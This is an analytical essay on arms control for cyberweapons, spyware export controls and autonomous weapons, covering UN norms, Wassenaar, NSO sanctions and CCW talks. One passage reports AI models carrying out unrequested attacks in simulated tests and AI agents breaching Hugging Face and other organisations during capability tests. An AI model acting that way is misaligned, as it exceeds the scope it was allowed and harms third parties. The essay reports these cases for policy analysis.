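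If states are holding back from cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, the reason could be the norm, fear of retaliation, or doubts about how useful such attacks are. The war in Ukraine helps to separate these explanations. Since 2022 Russia has bombed power stations and killed civilians, so respect for a norm has not led it to spare civilian infrastructure. It also had years of practice hacking the Ukrainian grid, and it has continued its cyberattacks during the war. One on the mobile operator Kyivstar in December 2023 cut off some 24 million subscribers. But missiles have done much more lasting damage, because a destroyed transformer can take months to replace, whereas engineers can close a tripped breaker by hand. Ukraine's delegate told the UN that one purpose of Russia's cyberattacks was to amplify the effects of missiles and drones. Nye cites research by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan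 Maness which found that leaders have several times preferred conventional weapons in wartime because their effects are more predictable.

The low usefulness of cyberattacks is a weaker explanation for restraint between the United States and China, because they are at peace. Neither can bomb the other's power stations without starting a war, so a cyberattack would be one of the few ways to do serious damage, and China has worked hard to prepare one. Fear of retaliation better explains why it has not attacked. China would also lose its access after an attack, because the victim would search its networks and close the way in. Volt Typhoon may therefore be saving its access for a war.

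Fear of side effects probably also contributes to restraint. Nye suggested that governments may avoid attacking the internet's core systems because their own economies depend on them. Russia experienced such side effects when its NotPetya attack also harmed Russian companies.

If a state had good reason to attack a weaker country and little to fear from it, but held back, that would be evidence that the norm works. Russia has done nearly the opposite with Ukraine. As with gas in the 1930s, the countries that suffered most were those least able to retaliate. The Polish case suggests that even belonging to a powerful alliance may not be enough protection.

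### Mazanec's forecast

In the summer of 2015, Brian Mazanec argued that norms constraining cyberwarfare might never emerge. He was replying to James Forsyth and Billy Pope, who had recently argued that the great powers would inevitably agree on rules for cyberspace. Mazanec had studied chemical and biological weapons, strategic bombing and nuclear weapons, and concluded that powerful states accept limits on a new weapon mainly when the limits serve their interests. China, Russia and the United States each seemed to expect to gain more from cyber operations than from restricting them.

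He gave several other reasons. Norms have a better chance if states agree on them before a weapon is widespread, and more than 30 countries were already building cyber capabilities into their military planning. No single state dominated the field as the United States had at the start of the nuclear age. Weak defences made people want rules but also made states want the means to retaliate. Because cyber weapons are hidden, planners can't easily judge their future value. *Bad News*, a shorter article of his, repeats this point and adds that countries less dependent on the internet have less to gain from restraint.

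The UN experts agreed on their norms within weeks, and all UN members later endorsed them. Mazanec was therefore too pessimistic about what governments would agree to, but more accurate about how they would behave. He thought a norm might spread quickly once it emerged, but expected secrecy and civilian uses of the technology to keep states from internalizing it. Attacks on civilian infrastructure have continued, and penalties have been slow and light. Accused governments still usually deny responsibility, which suggests they think admitting it would hurt them. CNAS, an American think tank, reached a similar view in *Geopolitics Keeps Overruling Cyber Norms, So What's the Alternative?* (2022).

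Mazanec thought the United States might lead by example because it seemed to avoid non-military targets. This part of his argument looks weaker now because of Trump's remark about Caracas and the accusations that Iran and China made at the UN in 2026, whether or not every accusation is true.

### The UN Global Mechanism

In July 2025, after four years of talks, states agreed by consensus to set up a permanent UN forum for these arguments, the Global Mechanism (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). Earlier UN groups on the subject had expired after a fixed term. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York on 20–24 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

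States at the session reopened the disagreement of 1999. Kommersant reports that Russia and several other states want legally binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, insist on voluntary ones. Cuba argued that voluntary norms depend on each government's political will, and that the yearly rise in attacks shows these norms are not enough. Ukraine answered that Russia has breached the UN Charter even though it is legally binding.

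Ukraine's answer, taken literally, would be an objection to every treaty. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better objection because it grew under a binding ban that had no inspectors. Mazanec compared Russia's support for a total ban on cyber weapons to Soviet support for the biological weapons ban. Even so, a cyber treaty would make violations clearly illegal, which might make sanctions easier to justify.

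The split extended beyond Russia and the West. Iran asked for additional norms but was content for them to be voluntary. China wanted new ones on AI, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Small Pacific states, which have few defences, mostly wanted governments to keep the promises they had already made. Tonga said that drafting new language took time away from helping states carry out the existing text. Israel opposed new norms as long as some states were ignoring the old ones. Pakistan wanted health care, energy and water to be strictly off-limits in war as well as in peace, which would close the largest gap in the taboo on attacking such targets.

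China's delegate said that one state openly declares that it will use cyber capabilities to destroy other countries' critical infrastructure, and that this completely violates the taboo on cyberwar. He did not name the state, but Kommersant thought he clearly meant the United States. The United States named Iran as a threat. Russia's delegate complained that a long-standing consensus against offensive use was collapsing because several states had written offensive operations into their official doctrines. These governments have offensive programmes of their own, so their complaints are little evidence of restraint, but they do show that governments still find it useful to accuse each other of breaking the rule.

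Vanuatu asked how anyone can know whether states are keeping their commitments. The European Union has published a paper on how it carries out each norm, and many delegations want to develop a voluntary checklist. These documents mostly describe laws, response teams and other defensive measures. They are useful for a country like Kiribati, which is still identifying its critical infrastructure, but a government could complete the whole checklist while its intelligence service was breaking into a neighbour's power grid.

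The forum also decides by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes. A single objection can also exclude an outside organisation. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied, and that Russia alone objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organisations that were blocked, so they have a stake. The blocked organisations include security companies, which do much of the detecting and tracing of attacks. Two working groups that may hear from outside experts are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, but they have no power to settle anything.

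### Who has the capability now

Mazanec named the United States, China, Russia and Israel as the states with the most sophisticated cyber weapons. Other governments can buy hacking tools from private companies, and AI is starting to supply some of the skill. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the model carried out a complex, unrequested attack in about 30% of simulated runs, up from about 6% for an earlier OpenAI model. A simulation is easier to attack than a defended power grid.

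AI systems have also broken into real organisations. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

No government is known to have ordered these break-ins. Norm F covers only what a state does or knowingly supports, and only intentional damage. The norm against letting attackers use a state's territory also depends on what the government knew. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. If agents broke into a power company in the same way during an international crisis, the country's government would probably suspect a hostile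 state first and might have to decide how to respond before anyone learned that agents were responsible.

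## Export controls on hacking tools and spyware

The UN's cyber norms address how governments use hacking tools. In 2013 a smaller group of governments tried to restrict the tools themselves through export controls. They had to define a software weapon in law, and their definition also covered much of the work of protecting computers.

### The Wassenaar entry of 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods among its member states. Members revise their common lists by consensus each December, and each government then writes the changes into its own law. The Australia Group's controls on chemicals work similarly. Wassenaar had 41 members in 2013, including Russia and the United States, according to cyberwar.nl's *"Intrusion software" now export-controlled as "dual-use" under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013). China and Israel were not members,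 although Israel uses the Wassenaar lists in its own controls.

The entry on "intrusion software" started as a British proposal, according to ExportLawBlog. To count as intrusion software, a program had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs so that the device would carry out instructions from outside.

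Both conditions describe spyware accurately. They also describe the code that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real, because that code must bypass a device's protections and make it carry out commands. The definition did not mention the owner's consent, which is the main difference between a hired tester and a criminal intruder, since both may run the same program on the same network.

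The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the intrusion software itself. If they had, a traveller with an infected phone might have become an illegal exporter. Access Now, a digital rights group, thought this separation was one reason people understood the controls so poorly. The controls on systems and software covered the servers that run spyware, but also the kits that companies use to test their own networks, and the controls on technical knowledge covered much of what a security researcher knows.

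Suppose a researcher in Boston finds an unknown flaw in a phone made in South Korea. She emails the manufacturer an explanation of the flaw and how an attacker could exploit it, so that its engineers can reproduce and fix it. Because her explanation also shows how to develop intrusion software, it arguably needed an export licence under the 2013 text. But the controls exempted anything publicly available, so she could have posted the same explanation online without a licence, and criminals could have read it before the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

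### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, published a draft rule titled *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The rule confirmed the broad reading. The controls would cover products for testing networks, as well as "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers." Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and would have to hand over source code if BIS asked.

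BIS promised to look favourably on some exports, such as those to commercial partners in allied countries. But it would presume denial for anything that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws that the maker does not yet know about. The Boston researcher wanted to tell the phone's manufacturer about a flaw because it was of this kind, so she could have faced a presumption of denial for reporting it. Explaining the flaw to a foreign colleague in Boston might also have counted as an export.

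BIS estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to prepare. The applicant would then have to wait for an answer while the phones remained open to attack.

The draft rule received almost 300 comments, and most of the substantial ones were hostile. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters objected that the text described the wrong things, that it would burden legitimate business with licence requirements, and that the control on technical knowledge could cripple research. Even Privacy International, which supported controls on surveillance exports, complained that the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for research. The United States decided that redrafting its own rule could not solve these problems, so it went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

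### The 2017 amendments and the final American rule

In December 2017 Wassenaar published three changes to its entry on intrusion software. The entry now covered tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software instead of everything that operated or communicated with it. It also excluded products that only provide basic updates. Most importantly for researchers, the control on technical knowledge no longer applied to "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it) or "cyber incident response" (sharing information to deal with an attack).

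BIS published its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. The rule requires a licence to export these tools, with an exception for most destinations. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, most sales to governments of listed countries of concern, or most sales to private buyers in a smaller group of countries that includes China and Russia. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission. A final version in May 2022 tightened the terms for some government buyers in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception for "Cybersecurity Items"* (2022).

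The researcher's legal position now depends on who receives her explanation and why:

| Rules | She emails it to the manufacturer for repair | She sells it to a private spyware company in Israel | She posts it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, 2013 | Licence arguably needed | Licence needed | Exempt |
| American draft, 2015 | Licence needed, possibly with a presumption of denial | Licence needed, possibly with a presumption of denial | Exempt |
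| Wassenaar, 2017 | No licence | Licence needed | Exempt |
| American rule, 2021–22 | No licence | Licence needed if she has reason to expect break-ins | Exempt |

The negotiators ended up with a test of purpose, much like the general purpose criterion for chemicals. The test is harder to apply to hacking tools because one copy of an exploit is enough for either legitimate or harmful use, so quantity doesn't indicate the buyer's intent. The exporter usually has to judge that intent.

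The revised rule is much better for defenders, but it probably does little to restrict spyware makers. BIS expected it to have minimal impact. Of 980 shipments from 2020 in the existing export categories that the rule touched, BIS calculated that 120 would need a licence application. Governments in the United States and elsewhere were also free to grant the licences. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, a 2019 academic review, still described many difficult problems in fitting such tools into multilateral controls. In March 2026 SIPRI published Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* to clarify how governments could use the controls, which suggests that many were still unsure after more than twelve years.

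### Blacklists, visa bans and lawsuits

The United States meanwhile began to act against particular companies. The best known is NSO Group, an Israeli firm whose Pegasus spyware can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, then read its messages, track its location and switch on its microphone and camera. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, to fight serious crime and terrorism, but researchers and reporters have repeatedly found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, activists and opposition politicians.

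In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and a smaller Israeli firm, Candiru, on its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to supply them, which the government refuses by default, as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains. The listing cuts NSO off from American technology and discourages banks and investors, but it does not stop the firm from selling Pegasus to other governments.

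President Biden also restricted federal agencies' own use of commercial spyware in 2023. In February 2024 the State Department announced visa bans for people involved in misusing such spyware, and that April it applied them to 13 people. It did not name them because American law keeps visa records confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how the department has used the policy since. During 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on seven people tied to Intellexa, a network of companies that sells the Predator spyware.

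WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for sending malware to about 1,400 phones. A jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages, but in October 2025 the judge found this excessive and cut the damages to $4 million, according to Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. The Thai narcotics police alone paid more than that for NSO's Pegasus spyware, spending 247.5 million baht from their 2014 budget, or more than $7 million at the time, according to The Thaiger's *เพกาซัส คืออะไร*. The judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, which could matter more than the damages because messaging apps offer a way into phones.

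#### A partial American reversal

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven people linked to the spyware maker Intellexa. The Treasury published no explanation, but an American official said the three had shown they were separating themselves from the business, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025). John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that detects spyware, asked whether and when they had stepped away, as MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* reports. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, remained under sanctions. Four months earlier, the immigration agency ICE had revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware maker. The Biden administration had suspended that contract.

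NSO hopes for similar treatment. In late 2025 it came under the control of American investors and appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel, as chairman. Friedman has promised to use his ties to the administration to win American police forces as customers. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*. It was still on the Entity List in March 2026, and by June the government had not updated the list since October 2025, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. The amount NSO has spent trying to get off the list suggests that being on it harms the company.

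### The Pall Mall Process

In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and campaigners about "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities." The term covers spyware, the trade in software flaws, and hackers for hire. The participants accepted from the start that such tools have legitimate uses, and have tried to set conditions for selling and using them.

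In April 2025, the Pall Mall Process adopted a Code of Practice for States that is, in its own words, "voluntary and non-binding." Twenty-one countries signed at the launch, according to AFCEA's *Regulating Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, and 27 had signed by July 2026. The code does not forbid governments to buy high-risk spyware. It also does not require them to tell a manufacturer when they buy or exploit an unknown flaw in its product, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* points out.

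Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Under them, firms should vet their customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. Firms face no penalties for ignoring the guidelines. Martin (2026) notes in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that any pressure is expected to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

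Of the 43 countries at the conference, only 14 endorsed the guidelines. They included the United States and Italy, which hosts several spyware companies. Israel did not endorse them, although NSO needs an Israeli government licence for every export. Greece, Ireland and Hungary did not either. In Greece, Predator is at the centre of a scandal over the surveillance of a journalist, an opposition politician and dozens of others. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* gives the full list of endorsers.

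Some critics think the Pall Mall Process does harm. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, argues that it moves governments "from a denialism of use to an embrace of use" (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*). She has a point, since governments that once hid their purchases can now present themselves as responsible customers. But secrecy did not protect anyone either, and critics can hold a government to its claim that it buys responsibly. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, wants governments to go further and agree on a binding, enforceable framework.

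### The market in 2026

British intelligence estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had bought commercial hacking tools, according to Mediafax's *Serviciile britanice*. Its 2023 estimate was more than 80. The count includes every country that has ever bought such tools, so it can only rise, and it doesn't show how many still use them. Still, about 20 new buyers in three years doesn't suggest restraint.

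Pegasus also still works. Citizen Lab found with "high confidence" that somebody used it in 2026 to infect the phone of Vladan Djokic, the rector of Belgrade's university and a supporter of the student protests. According to KSAT's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026), rights groups had reported in September that at least 14 other activists and students had been hacked. Serbian authorities have denied responsibility for earlier attacks of this kind.

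NSO has lost much of its value. Investors valued it at about $1 billion in 2019, and its new owners reportedly paid tens of millions of dollars for control. The blacklisting probably contributed, as did lawsuits and bad publicity. Other companies took some of the business, so NSO's decline is weak evidence of harm to the market as a whole.

Prices for the software flaws that spyware depends on have risen. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, and in 2019 it offered $2 million. By 2024 a competitor, Crowdfense, was advertising $5 million to $7 million. The comparison is rough because these are advertised prices for slightly different goods. Prices have probably risen more because Apple has made iPhones harder to break into than because of export controls.

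### Controlling firms instead of code

Spyware is easier to restrict than most code because customers more or less rent it. Phone makers keep fixing security flaws, so an old copy of Pegasus soon stops working on updated phones, and the customer keeps needing new exploits. The Thai police say they stopped using Pegasus in October 2020 because they had no budget to renew the licence.

The seller may also run part of the system. Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show that the company operates the servers that deliver Pegasus and monitors its customers' systems. On 2 December 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, claimed that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government collected when it spied on him and others (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO says that only its customers can see such material,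 and Tusk offered no public proof. If Amnesty is right, though, NSO could cut off an abusive customer, a risk that a government does not face when it has copied a hacking tool. Officials could make cutting off abusive customers a condition of an export licence.

Firms also have owners, bank accounts and staff who want to travel, and a government can put pressure on all of these without defining intrusion software. That makes company sanctions more practical than the Wassenaar entry. But sanctioned firms can adapt, and their customers can switch suppliers. Intellexa operated through what the Treasury called a "complex international web" of companies. In Thailand, researchers confirmed at least 30 Pegasus infections between October 2020 and November 2021. The police said they stopped using the spyware early in that period, so either another Thai agency had it or the police account was incomplete.

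The larger obstacle is that the governments that would have to enforce the rules also buy these tools, and few want to ban something their own police and intelligence services use. Poland has gone furthest in punishing misuse. In December 2026, its prosecutors announced charges against nine people over Pegasus. As with the Syrian arrests over gas attacks, the charges came only after the government responsible had lost power.

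The effect of controlling firms also depends on whether governments need them. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in April 2026 that AI makes it possible to find and exploit existing flaws on a large scale. A government that could do this itself would have less reason to buy from NSO, and the Pall Mall Process does not cover tools that governments develop themselves.

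## Autonomous weapons

Governments can restrict spyware by pressuring the companies that sell it. Autonomous weapons, however, belong to the armed forces, and the feature campaigners want to restrict can be a software setting.

An autonomous weapon "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator," according to *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses such weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A weapon still fits this description if a person activates it and sets the type of target beforehand, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explains. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto any enemy radar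 it detects.

### One drone, three ways to attack

A small attack drone in Ukraine carries a camera, a radio and an explosive charge. In the simplest version, a pilot watches the video and steers the drone into its target. If the drone also has a small computer, the pilot can mark a truck on the screen, and the software will keep the drone pointed at the truck even if the radio link fails. The pilot chooses the target in both cases. With different software, the pilot could send the drone to a stretch of road and let the software choose the target, attacking the first thing it recognises as a military truck.

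An observer on the ground could not tell these drones apart. The last two might look the same even to someone who opened them up, because software for following a truck has much in common with software for finding one. An army could turn one into the other with a software update the night before an attack.

Because the draft definition says "can," a drone that can choose its own targets counts as an autonomous weapon even while a pilot is flying it. Finding an autonomous targeting mode in a captured drone shows that the enemy could have used it, but not whether they ever switched it on.

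### What is known from the battlefield

The most famous case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down retreating soldiers in 2020 with armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link, but it did not say whether a Kargu-2 had chosen a target itself or killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks.

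In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had already carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. This is among the clearest public claims of autonomous attacks in the war, but it comes from the company selling the drone, and nobody has independently confirmed it.

The evidence is much better for drones that finish an attack on a target a pilot has chosen. Software guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is often strongest. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. RBC-Ukraine reported in November 2026 that operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of steering each one.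 Manufacturers in Ukraine expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but they expect a person to keep making the decision to strike.

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The wreckage contained a small American-designed AI computer, which supports that claim, but Ukraine has not shown publicly that a particular V2U attacked without human approval.

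The American and Israeli targeting systems used in Iran and Gaza suggest targets to people, so they are not autonomous weapons. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises reporting by the *Washington Post*, the American military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Even a large staff would have limited time to examine each target at that rate, which is about one every 86 seconds.

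### The experts' report of September 2026

Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to agree on the elements of an "instrument" without prejudging what kind it would be. The experts could therefore propose rules but not decide whether they would be binding. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text.

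On 3 September 2026, a day before the deadline, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. He told the session that he had dropped one disputed paragraph, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some governments rejected the word "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties they already had. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which covered manufacturing among other things. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum it needed and warned against further cuts.

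The text got weaker anyway. According to IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day and removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost references to design, development and ethics, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Of these properties, traceability would have mattered most to anyone investigating an attack.

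The experts adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. Diplomats had doubted they would, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), published the same day. The report contains an agreed description of autonomous weapons, which the group had been unable to reach for years, and affirms that complying with the law of armed conflict requires human judgement and control.

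That wording does not require a person to approve each attack. A government can argue that a commander who chose the area, the hours and the type of target has already exercised judgement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive is similarly flexible, since it calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgement. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released one by late September.

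### What governments want

Russia's delegate spoke at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He thought autonomous weapons had big advantages, including for compliance with that law. He agreed that people must keep control of them, but said that each state should decide how.

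The United States praised the report but asked for more time for experts to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. France also listed the review of modified systems as unresolved. Both governments thus left open whether an approved drone needs another review when a software update gives it a new ability. The United States also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their legal duties. In November it proposed stretching any negotiations over five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

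Supporters of a treaty wanted one within a year. Austria argued that more deliberation would not settle the issues the experts had failed to settle in their last week. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for two limits that go beyond existing law, one of which is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a serious risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

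Its second proposal would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These stay military objects, whereas a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and lose that status when they get off, possibly before the weapon arrives.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Support had not grown since 2024, when a resolution on the subject had 166 votes in favour and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and fewer governments were ready to go further. By August 2026, just over 70 had said they would negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according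 to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The campaign counted more than 95 that spoke for a treaty at the Review Conference.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. On the first day, Russia objected to observers taking part, including the European Union and campaign groups, so delegations had to meet informally, and the organisers cancelled several formal sessions. Arguments over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were following the convention's existing rules. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over the exclusion of states that had not joined the convention, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which retells a report in the *Guardian*.

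On 21 November, delegates agreed that the experts would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument "by consensus." In 2028 the experts are also to recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is still possible, but any member, including Russia, can block both its content and its legal status.

Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the United States had looked for a compromise. Russia was less isolated than the 2024 vote suggests. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States and Israel as opponents of binding commitments too. According to the *Guardian*, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement. France's position was less clear, because it had said in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate and in November was promoting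 a mix of binding and non-binding rules. Ukraine, which has strong reasons to want autonomous drones, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement." The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Greek site Infocom reported that an unnamed diplomat from a country that wants a treaty told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

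Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In den Bosch raised this possibility in a March 2026 Reuters interview with Le Poidevin. Russia would be unlikely to join, and a rule that binds only its neighbours may not last. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

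### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often point out that the CCW has already banned one weapon before armies used it widely. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The protocol forbids using or transferring such lasers but does not cover making or keeping them, and it has no inspectors. No army has openly used them in battle since.

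The ban on blinding lasers came just in time, as the American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser and a Chinese company was advertising a portable one at arms fairs. The Red Cross had spent years gathering evidence from eye specialists, and Human Rights Watch had publicised the American programmes. The United States changed its policy weeks before the vote and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser that autumn.

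States gave up very little by agreeing to ban blinding lasers. They kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and disable cameras, and the protocol does not cover blindness that such lasers cause incidentally. Armies could still put enemy soldiers out of action by shooting them. A cheap blinding weapon would also have threatened every army's own soldiers, and many people considered permanent blindness worse than other wounds. A breach would probably have been obvious because army doctors would have seen a sudden increase in soldiers with burned retinas.

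In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that the laser ban had features, common to successful bans, that a ban on autonomous weapons would lack. The laser ban covered a narrow class of weapons that armies had not adopted and could easily do without. Autonomous weapons, in her view, were already in service, did things that other weapons could not, and had no agreed definition. Her points overlap with the criteria that Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth later drew from a longer list of cases.

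Events since 2015 have mostly supported her. The war in Ukraine has made autonomy far more valuable, whereas nobody has found much use for a blinding laser. But her objection about the definition has weakened because Russia, the United States and China accepted a common description in September 2026.

Her case is also weaker against the Red Cross's proposal than against a general ban. Like the laser protocol, a rule against autonomous weapons that target people would leave armies many options, including autonomous weapons for use against missiles, radars and tanks. But violations would be harder to identify from victims' injuries than under the laser protocol, because a drone causes the same wounds whether a pilot or a program selected the target.

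### Checking that a human approved the attack

Suppose states agreed that a person must approve each attack. A drone then kills three soldiers, and their government claims that nobody approved the strike. The attacker says an operator did.

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles prohibited only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent measurement for AI systems. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

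#### Inspecting the code

The rule about approval is easier to inspect for than Fujimoto and Benz's problem suggests, because inspectors would only have to check whether the drone's program can start an attack without a signal from the operator, not predict everything the drone might do. That step is often written in ordinary code that a specialist can read, even if the drone recognises trucks with a neural network that nobody can interpret.

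A later update could change the answer. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints of the approved program and the programs on other drones, but they would need access to those drones, which an army at war would be unlikely to allow. Letting the enemy's inspectors read the recognition software would also show the enemy how to fool it. And if the law allowed the same drone to attack radars without approval, finding an autonomous mode in it would not show whether the attack on the three soldiers had been approved.

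#### Sealed records of engagements

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed that states record each engagement, including what the operator saw and did, and keep the recording. To prevent later tampering, states would run the recording through a mathematical function that turns any file into a short code. Changing a single frame of video would change the code, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the code alone.

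An international body would hold the codes, and the army would keep the videos. If someone challenged the attack on the three soldiers, the army would hand over only that recording. The body would recompute the recording's code and compare it with the one it held. A match would show that nobody had altered the file since the army sealed it. The army's other recordings would stay secret, which gives this method some of the advantages of managed access in a chemical plant.

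A match would not show that the recording was genuine when it was sealed. An army could let a program press the approval button and then seal a record of the press. It would have to do this routinely, however, because it couldn't know in advance which attacks someone would challenge. It could also seal no record of some attacks. Investigators would notice only if they learned of such an attack from another source and asked for the recording.

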